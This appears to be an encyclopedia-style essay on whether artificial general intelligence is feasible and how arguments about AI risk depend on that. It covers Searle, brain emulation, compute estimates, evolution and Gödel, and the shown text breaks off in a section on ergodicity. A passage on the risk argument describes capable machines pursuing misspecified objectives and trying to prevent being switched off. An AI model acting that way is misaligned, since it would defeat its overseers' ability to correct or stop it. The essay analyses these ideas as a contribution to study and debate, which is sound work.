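# Is artificial general intelligence feasible, and do arguments about AI risk depend on it?

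## What general and narrow AI mean, and where feasibility enters the risk argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs about as well as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether anyone can build one. The dispute matters outside those fields because many people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that machines will match or exceed general human intelligence. Some of them warn of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics who think the assumption is false often dismiss the warnings. Whether they are right to do so depends on what "general intelligence" and "feasible" mean, and on how far the warnings rely on that assumption.

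### From chess computers to superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system built for one restricted domain. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it could not play checkers. They compare such programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal can learn to build what the other builds, but a human who watches them can learn both. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also doubt that human intelligence is truly general, since people are much better at some cognitive tasks than at others. Definitions of AGI therefore refer to the range of human abilities and do not require competence at everything.

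General-purpose AI is a system that handles many distinct tasks competently, whether or not it reaches human level. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text, are the existing example. By 2022 they could write poems, essays and computer programs and pass entrance exams for the learned professions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. As recently as 2016, a panel of seventeen researchers found no general-purpose AI among the approaches it considered, according to AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)*, which summarizes a report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

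No existing system is generally agreed to be an AGI, partly because definitions differ widely in how much they require. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which he simply calls "AI". A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers used the standard of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could meet Chalmers's definition and still fall far short of the survey's. Other researchers have tried to turn the definition into a score.

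A superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, and none exists. Chalmers describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, though he concedes that this assumes a measure of intelligence that applies to any system. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, denies that such a measure exists. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019 that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it (Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*). This reply is enough for discussing risk, because it shows that one species can dominate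 another even if Kelly is right that no single number captures intelligence.

### Having a mind and performing like one

Many writers use "strong AI" as another name for AGI. In 1980, however, the philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. He contrasted it with weak AI, the modest view that computers are useful tools for simulating mental abilities. AGI, defined by performance, neither requires a mind nor follows from having one. An unconscious machine that did every office job as well as a person would be an AGI, while a conscious machine with the abilities of a lizard would not.

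Searle argues against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, matching symbols by their shapes, and passes back correct answers without knowing that they are answers. The people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer running a program does only what he does in the room.

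Philosophers have contested this argument for more than forty years, but even if it is sound, it puts no limit on what the room can do. Searle stipulates that the answers are correct and denies only that understanding comes with them. If the slips of paper were orders to buy and sell shares, and clerks outside carried them out, the money would move whether or not anybody in the room understood the orders. A machine affects the world through its outputs, and the argument leaves those unchanged. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and argues that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

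Searle himself thought his view bore on safety. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people are "not a real danger", because such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". A commenter in the discussion thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) quotes a passage in which Searle anticipates the reply that only behaviour matters. He grants that behaviour is enough when a computer flies aircraft or wins at chess, but argues that if the worry is a malicious superintelligence, the malice must be real, and real malice requires consciousness.

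The worry is that AI could cause harm without malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) answers Searle with an example of this. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In 2012, defective code in the trading algorithms of the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in forty-five minutes and lost 440 million dollars. The algorithms had no motives, but they efficiently did something their programmers had not intended. Bostrom had also written, in the book Searle was reviewing, that "true intentionality", the capacity of a mind to have thoughts about things, was irrelevant to his concerns. Consciousness could still matter if a machine needed it to plan and to model other minds as well as people do, which MIRI admits nobody can rule out. A mindless machine would then be less capable. The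 Chinese room cannot support that claim, because it begins with a mindless system that performs perfectly.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

A person who asks whether AGI is feasible may be asking whether it is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow some arrangement of matter that performs as the definition requires. They may instead be asking whether it is achievable, meaning that people could find such an arrangement with methods and resources they could obtain, including the right algorithms and enough computing power, data, money and time. Or they may be asking whether AGI will be built.

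Anything that people are going to build is achievable, and anything achievable is physically possible, but the reverse does not hold in either case. A proof that AGI is physically impossible would therefore settle all three questions. If AGI were proved physically possible, we would still not know whether it is achievable or whether people are going to build it.

Chalmers distinguishes being able to build human-level AI from actually building it. His premise is that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from exercising a capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. So the premise is about what people will become able to do, and it becomes a prediction of what they will do only if one also expects no defeater. Chalmers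 admits that the distinction is not sharp. If a project runs out of resources, one may say either that circumstances stopped people from using their capacity or that they never had it.

With these meanings fixed, some disputes that seem to be about whether AGI is feasible turn out to be mostly about timing. In 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to the alarm that Bostrom's ideas had set off by telling the public to relax. With spectacular luck, he said, the next thirty years would bring machines with "the intentionality of a lizard". This was a prediction about what people would build by the 2040s. Bostrom held that human-level machines are achievable at some point, and he was more cautious about dates than the AI researchers in a survey he discussed. They gave a 90 per cent chance of such machines by 2070, while he put the chance that they still wouldn't exist by 2075, or even by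 2100, at more than 10 per cent. Brooks's forecast and Bostrom's claim can both be true. The two still differ on how long such machines will take and whether preparation should start before they arrive.

A better-known disagreement is harder to explain away. AI100's panel, which included Brooks, wrote in 2016 that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell replied that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. He complained that the report contained no argument for the claim, and asked what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain".

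Russell took "possible" to mean physically possible. The panel may have meant something weaker, since it was writing about life in a typical North American city over the following fifteen years and the sentence draws a contrast with films. But "on the horizon" already covers the near future, so "or probably even possible" must add a further claim. If the panel meant physical impossibility, Russell's question about atoms is a strong reply. The question doesn't answer the weaker claim that people will never find the right arrangement, because an arrangement of atoms can be possible and stay undiscovered. Russell's complaint that the panel gave no argument applies on either reading.

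### Where the premise stands in the risk argument

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, treated the feasibility of thinking machines separately from their consequences. He believed such machines were possible, but in a 1951 talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme, he assumed them only "for the sake of argument" when discussing what building them would lead to (Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*). His claims about the consequences are therefore conditional, and they can be true even if nobody ever builds such a machine. To turn them into a warning, someone has to add the premise that such machines will be built.

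The usual modern argument adds exactly that. Its steps, which Russell and Chalmers supply between them, are these:

1. Developers will build AGI.
2. AGI will soon lead to machines far more capable than people.
3. Those machines will pursue objectives that their designers failed to specify completely and correctly.
4. A machine that pursues a faulty objective with far more than human capability will do harm on a global scale, and people will be unable to stop it.
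5. Therefore AI will cause a catastrophe, unless designers change the way they build it.

Line 1 is the strong premise that AGI will be built. Line 2 goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design still better machines. For line 3, MIRI quotes a short mathematical argument from Russell. If an objective mentions only *k* of the world's *n* variables, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective holds them back. For example, a sufficiently powerful system told to shorten journeys across a city would have no reason to limit noise or preserve the parks if its objective left them out. Line 4 relies on the idea that a machine cannot reach its objective once it has been switched off, so a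 capable machine will try to prevent that, whatever its objective is.

Line 1 requires AGI to be feasible in the most demanding sense, that somebody will build it. Showing that AGI is physically possible is not enough to establish this, though showing that it is impossible would refute it. The argument does not require certainty. If it is read as a forecast, the probability of catastrophe by this route is the probability of line 1 multiplied by those of lines 2, 3 and 4, each assuming that the earlier lines are true. For example, if the last three probabilities were one half each, lowering the chance of AGI from 80 to 10 per cent would lower the chance of catastrophe by this route from 10 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

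Some sceptics stress this chain of conditions and say that if any one of them failed, the predicted catastrophe would not happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the objection, arguing that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. This is a different argument, about danger that may not depend on AGI, and it does not defend the chain.

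Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, state the central thought: increasingly capable systems could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. An argument along these lines starts from the tasks that developers set. Some tasks are precisely specified, which means that someone can write down the correct behaviour, and check it in advance, for the inputs the system will meet. Sorting invoices by date is one. An open-ended task is given as an outcome to reach, in situations and by means that nobody has listed in advance, such as making a company more profitable. The argument then runs:

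1. Developers aim at systems for open-ended tasks and partly succeed, whether or not AGI ever results.
2. Nobody can write down in advance the correct behaviour for such tasks, so a system may competently pursue something its designers did not want.
3. A system can be capable enough to do catastrophic harm in this way without matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
4. Therefore AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody ever builds AGI.

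Line 1 is now the weaker premise. Anyone who expects developers to build AGI on purpose will accept it, and so may many people who think AGI is a fantasy. The conclusion is also more modest, with "could" replacing the usual "will". Much of what the strong premise supported now depends on line 3, the claim that a partial success is dangerous enough. Critch and Krueger call extinction without AGI conceivable, but they say that showing it to be likely is not their main aim.

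## The arguments that general machine intelligence is physically possible

Russell asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, which left the burden of proof with those who call AGI impossible. Other writers argue directly that AGI is possible, and they all start from the fact that brains exist. They argue that a computer could simulate a brain, that engineers could copy one in detail, or that engineers could repeat what evolution achieved, since evolution had no foresight.

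### Simulation

According to the simulation argument, a computer can simulate a brain because the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. A good enough simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, so a computer could do whatever a brain does.

The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a computer can simulate any physical system. Only some of the ideas behind it have been proved. In 1936 Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. He proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate all the others, and that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem). The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the further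 claim that Turing's machines can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea, though every serious attempt to make the idea precise has led to the same set of computable functions. The thesis is also limited to what people can compute by following procedures, and doesn't cover the physical workings of the brain.

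In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch conjectured that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He argued that quantum theory is compatible with this if the computer is itself a quantum computer. A weaker claim has been proved. If a quantum system has finitely many distinguishable states and we know its laws, an ordinary computer can calculate its behaviour to any desired accuracy, although the work may grow exponentially with the number of particles. No proof covers nature as a whole, because nobody knows the final laws of physics.

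Even if a system obeys familiar equations, a computer may not be able to simulate it. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a solution to the ordinary wave equation in which a computer can calculate the starting state but not a later one. Their wave depends on infinitely fine detail, which real matter probably lacks, so it is a poor model of a brain. But their result is a reason to treat the principle as a conjecture about physics that mathematics alone cannot prove.

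The premise that the brain is a physical system is empirical. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that every organ of the body appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws. He thinks the most important remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, which holds that nonphysical processes affect what the brain does and that no machine can reproduce them. He sees little evidence for this view but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

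The last step concerns only outputs, so Searle's doubts about whether a program understands anything do not affect it. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The program really writes music, whether or not the music is good. The same is true of programs that produce answers, plans and designs.

So the conclusion is only as secure as a conjecture about physics and an empirical claim about brains. But the argument needs only approximate simulation of one warm, noisy organ that keeps working when its parts jitter, whereas the full principle is about perfect simulation of everything. Even if brains do something that no computer can, machine intelligence might still be possible. Chalmers notes that the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that brains exploit nonalgorithmic quantum processes, still regards the brain as a mechanical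 system. If Penrose is right, engineers could try to build machines that exploit the same processes, though these would not be computers in the ordinary sense.

Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that cognition is not computable, and that no such proof is as widely accepted as the proof that the halting problem is not computable. He sets physical limits aside. He concludes that there is no known logical reason to expect failure, which is weaker than a reason to expect success. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, called it a "conjecture" that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Some, including Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, still reject that conjecture. They deny that anyone could model a system as complex as the brain well enough.

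### Emulation

Chalmers's emulation argument is more ambitious, because its conclusion is about what people will be able to do:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers again uses "AI" to mean human-level AI and "before long" to mean within centuries. He uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so premise 3 is nearly true by definition. Premise 1 is the empirical claim already discussed, and premise 2 is the most likely to be false.

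Chalmers defends premise 2 partly by repeating the simulation argument: microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and simulating them closely enough would emulate any machine. This supports physical possibility but gives little reason to think that people will be able to do it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, point out that atom-by-atom simulations typically cover billionths of a second or less, and at best a few millionths. The channels that let a neuron fire often need thousandths of a second or longer, so emulating even one neuron this way currently looks unrealistic. Premise 2 therefore depends on a coarser description being good enough, such as a network of simplified neurons, and nobody knows which details can be left out. Hormone-like signals between neurons may matter, and so may the brain's many cells that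 are not neurons.

Chalmers also supports premise 2 by appealing to the general progress of science, which we can check against the record. An emulation project needs a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of living neurons at work, and a model that fits the two together. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with neuron counts from *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 overview by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle.

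| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 16,000 cells | Small patches, in hospital patients |

The human sample is about a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons.

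Research on the worm C. elegans shows that a complete wiring map is not enough to predict what a nervous system does. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and it has only about 300 neurons. Today's models of it can crawl realistically, but they do not reproduce some of its other behavior, such as seeking out its preferred temperature and learning from experience. One reason is that signals often take routes that the wiring diagram does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Researchers found this by activating the worm's neurons with light and measuring how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs.

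Results for the fly are more encouraging. A whole-brain model built from its connectome reproduced known feeding and grooming behaviour, and 91 per cent of the model's 164 experimental predictions were correct. But nobody has yet simulated a fly brain with normal background activity in all its neurons.

Larger brains are harder to map and record. Mapping a mammal's complete wiring mainly takes money and time, because anatomists can slice and photograph dead tissue for as long as they need. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that having people correct the tracing errors in a mouse connectome would alone cost 7 to 21 billion dollars. Software may greatly reduce that cost. A recent preprint reports an 84-fold increase in correction speed, which other groups have yet to confirm. Recording neural activity is harder because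 the animal has to be alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then inferring the behaviour of human neurons from their structure. Whether that inference will work is probably the largest open question behind premise 2.

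The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. One of the institute's investigators co-wrote the emulation report that its overview draws on, so the two are not independent opinions. People who work on emulation are also the most likely to believe in it.

### How much a brain computes

Estimates of the brain's computation usually start from the amount needed to simulate one neuron, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOPS. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives about 1,000 FLOPS for a very simple model of a neuron and 1,200,000 for one that tracks its electrical currents realistically. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the realistic model. Models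 that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives roughly 10¹⁴ FLOPS for the simple model and 10¹⁷ for the realistic one. The lowest and highest estimates are about 10¹¹ and 10²¹ FLOPS, a factor of ten billion apart. Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much detail matters, which also weakens premise 2.

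More recent figures fall inside this range. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS per neuron for a mouse, or about 10¹⁴ FLOPS for its whole brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method. He judged that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

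Memory and experimental data limit brain emulation more than raw speed does. A single modern graphics chip can already do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 288 gigabytes. For the field as a whole, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a lack of experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. Without that data, researchers would not know what to calculate, even with a computer capable of 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

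### Evolution

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, so people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it too, and faster. The argument does not require copying the brain. Chalmers adds that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to exclude divine help and extraordinary luck. He thinks the argument makes at least a prima facie case.

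Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the evolutionary argument. In the first, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not very hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers, breeding programs and keeping the ones that do best. Both versions depend on the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, which our own existence does not prove.

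The fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth may tell us little about how likely it was to do so, because of an observation selection effect. Every observer who evolved will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however improbable that was. This would be true whether human-level intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the planets where it never arose have nobody to wonder about the odds.

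How little it tells us depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. For example, God might toss a fair coin and create ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If you are one of the people created, you should think heads and tails equally likely under self-sampling alone, but tails a hundred times likelier if you add self-indication.

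Self-indication favors hypotheses with more observers, so it rescues the evolutionary argument almost by itself, since there would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily. But it does so almost regardless of the evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biological evidence made it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence is hard to evolve, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is easy. Anyone who finds that absurd has to look to the fossil record for evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

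Shulman and Bostrom look for traits that evolved more than once. The selection effect guarantees that each step toward humans happened at least once in our own line of descent, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example. If complex learning were extremely improbable, it should not have evolved in so many lineages.

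This leaves fewer steps in the evolution of intelligence that could have required extreme luck, and Shulman's slides on the subject describe those that remain. The step from the intelligence of an octopus or a crow to that of a human might be very hard, and no second human-level species exists to show otherwise. Humans took over the niche and drove their nearest relatives extinct, which may have prevented one from evolving. Alternatively, the lucky step might have come earlier. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and those early neurons may have been unusually easy to build on. Eyes similarly evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

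Timing provides further evidence on both sides. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that is habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion. If it usually appeared quickly, we should have expected it much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, and that we are a lucky exception. The same reasoning limits how many very improbable steps were involved. On planets where intelligence does evolve, such steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth had about a billion years left, so there were probably no more than about seven such steps. At most one of them is likely to fall in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

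Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under self-sampling, the evidence is still consistent with extreme hardness but rules out many specific ways it could be true. That seems right, so the argument is a modest reason for optimism about engineering.

Rerunning evolution on a computer looks much harder. They estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons, and that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS (though multiplying their inputs gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴). The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip a lot, since much of evolution was selection for things like immune systems, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

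### What the universal approximation theorem adds

Developers today mostly search for intelligent programs by training neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. People sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem as a guarantee that this search can succeed. George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved early versions of it in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

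*g*(*x*) = *a*₁σ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *a*ₙσ(*wₙ*·*x* + *bₙ*),

whose output differs from *f*(*x*) by less than ε for every input in the set. Here σ is a fixed bending function, and the *a*s, *w*s and *b*s are the weights. So if there is a continuous function from situations to competent responses, and someone can write the situations as lists of numbers within fixed bounds, then some network comes as close to that function as anyone could want.

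This theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. It puts no useful limit on *n*, so the network might need more units than there are atoms to build them from. It also doesn't give a way to find the weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on a finite set of examples, and this process can stall. Even if the error reaches zero, infinitely many functions agree on those examples and differ elsewhere. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy for inputs outside the set on which the network approximates the function.

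Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but nobody took this as evidence that they would soon produce intelligent behaviour. The universal approximation theorem for neural networks rules out the objection that they are too simple in form to represent such behaviour. It doesn't show that training can find the right network.

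### Possibility without a price or a date

All of these arguments about the brain assume that it works by ordinary physical processes. If it does, human-level performance is certainly physically possible, because about 1.2 litres of tissue already achieve it. The selection effect doesn't weaken this conclusion, since a brain that arose by a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident would still show that such performance is possible. The simulation argument then makes it very likely that something other than tissue could do the same, and the emulation argument describes a way to build it without first understanding intelligence. The arguments are not independent, because anyone who rejects the shared assumption can resist all of them at once. But accepting it leaves little reason to call AGI physically impossible.

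Something can be physically possible without being achievable. A universal machine may need more steps than the universe has time for, and an emulation may need measurements that nobody can take. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who championed the evolutionary argument, compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible for heavier-than-air bodies before people mastered it. Birds were equally good evidence of this in 1500 BC and in 1900, so they gave no indication of when people would fly. The physics of neurons and the history of life were likewise the same in 1850 as they are now, so they give no reason to expect general machine intelligence in 2030 rather than 2300. Chalmers's "within centuries" comes from extrapolating scientific progress, and his own forecast rested on his reading of the history of AI. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not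 before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and nobody had come close.

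## The arguments that machines cannot in principle match human intelligence

Anyone who accepts that brains are physical but holds that machines can never match them has to name something that brains can do and machines cannot. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that it lies in mathematics, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it lies in practical skill. In a book on the question, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that brains and their surroundings change in ways that no mathematical model can capture.

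### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, precise enough that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if no derivation in it leads to a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some truths about numbers. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

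Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Any machine is a formal system in physical form.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot prove.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have a Gödel statement of its own.

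The usual objection is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a machine running F can prove that too. To assert G itself, someone has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A human would therefore be ahead of the machine only if people could establish the consistency of whatever system describes their own reasoning, and nobody knows how to do that. Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms he thought were plainly true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

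The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections. Lucas's answer was that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, so human inconsistency is more like an occasional malfunction than a feature of the design. Even if so, correcting the contradictions they notice doesn't prove that none are left. Rapaport adds that a second computer could prove that the first one's Gödel sentence, G, is unprovable and recognise that it is true, so humans aren't the only ones who can see this from outside.

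Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes Penrose's argument by contradiction. Suppose that some system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove it, even though F′ was supposed to contain everything I can work out by assuming that I am F. Penrose concluded that no such F exists. However, the contradiction could equally come from the premise that I know my reasoning is sound. Chalmers argued in 1995 that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a machine.

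Even if the argument succeeded, it would matter little for AGI defined by performance. It would show that people can recognise the truth of one peculiar kind of statement that a given machine cannot prove. A machine could lack that ability and still do the work of an engineer, a lawyer or nearly any mathematician.

### Know-how

From the 1960s onward, Dreyfus argued that much of what people know is know-how that they can't put into words. A carpenter feels that the plane is about to catch in the grain and eases off, without consulting a rule. AI researchers at the time wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand, so they were bound to leave out whatever nobody could state. Dreyfus held that people acquire know-how by having a body, growing up and taking part in a culture, and that computers do none of these things.

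Dreyfus was largely right about handwritten rules. His argument has much less force against programs that learn from examples, because nobody has to state what they learn. Strong players of the board game Go often can't explain why a move is good, yet in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland rejected the suggestion that such successes had made Dreyfus obsolete. He argued that Go is a small, closed world, and that computers will never have humanlike intelligence as long as they don't grow up, belong to a culture and act in our world. He particularly emphasized their poor grasp of cause and effect.

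Since then, large language models have learned to discuss everyday life and write working software without a body or a childhood, so much of a culture can evidently be learned from its texts. Manual skill supports Dreyfus better, because a program trained on every book about carpentry still can't plane a door. But nothing in principle prevents a machine from having a body, and Turing suggested in 1950 that people might educate a machine like a child. Even if Dreyfus and Fjelland are right about what intelligence requires, they haven't shown that engineers can't build a machine that meets those requirements.

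### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry, runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the book against the theoretical arguments for AGI and against the evidence of rising test scores.

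Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument in eight steps. The essential ones are these:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of such systems well enough.
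4. Therefore nobody can build an AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for systems with seven features, which Simon (2023) summarises in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time, and its parts are of different kinds that interact in different ways. Several physical forces act in it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its interface with its surroundings keeps shifting. Tiny differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, the property that the argument in the 2026 paper mostly relies on. The weather and the stock market are examples of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith call the opposite kind "logic systems". Explicit equations can capture the behaviour of these systems, and Landgrebe and Smith put all machines in this class.

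Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who argue that people will never have the equations a computer would need to calculate what a brain does. They don't deny that a computer could do this if someone supplied the right equations. They first made the argument for conversation alone, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They reasoned that an AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, but that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program can implement one and there can be no AGI.

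### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average of that quantity over one very long history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity *X*(*t*) that varies with time, this means

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*].

The left side follows a single history for a time *T*, and E[*X*], the expected value, averages across histories. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

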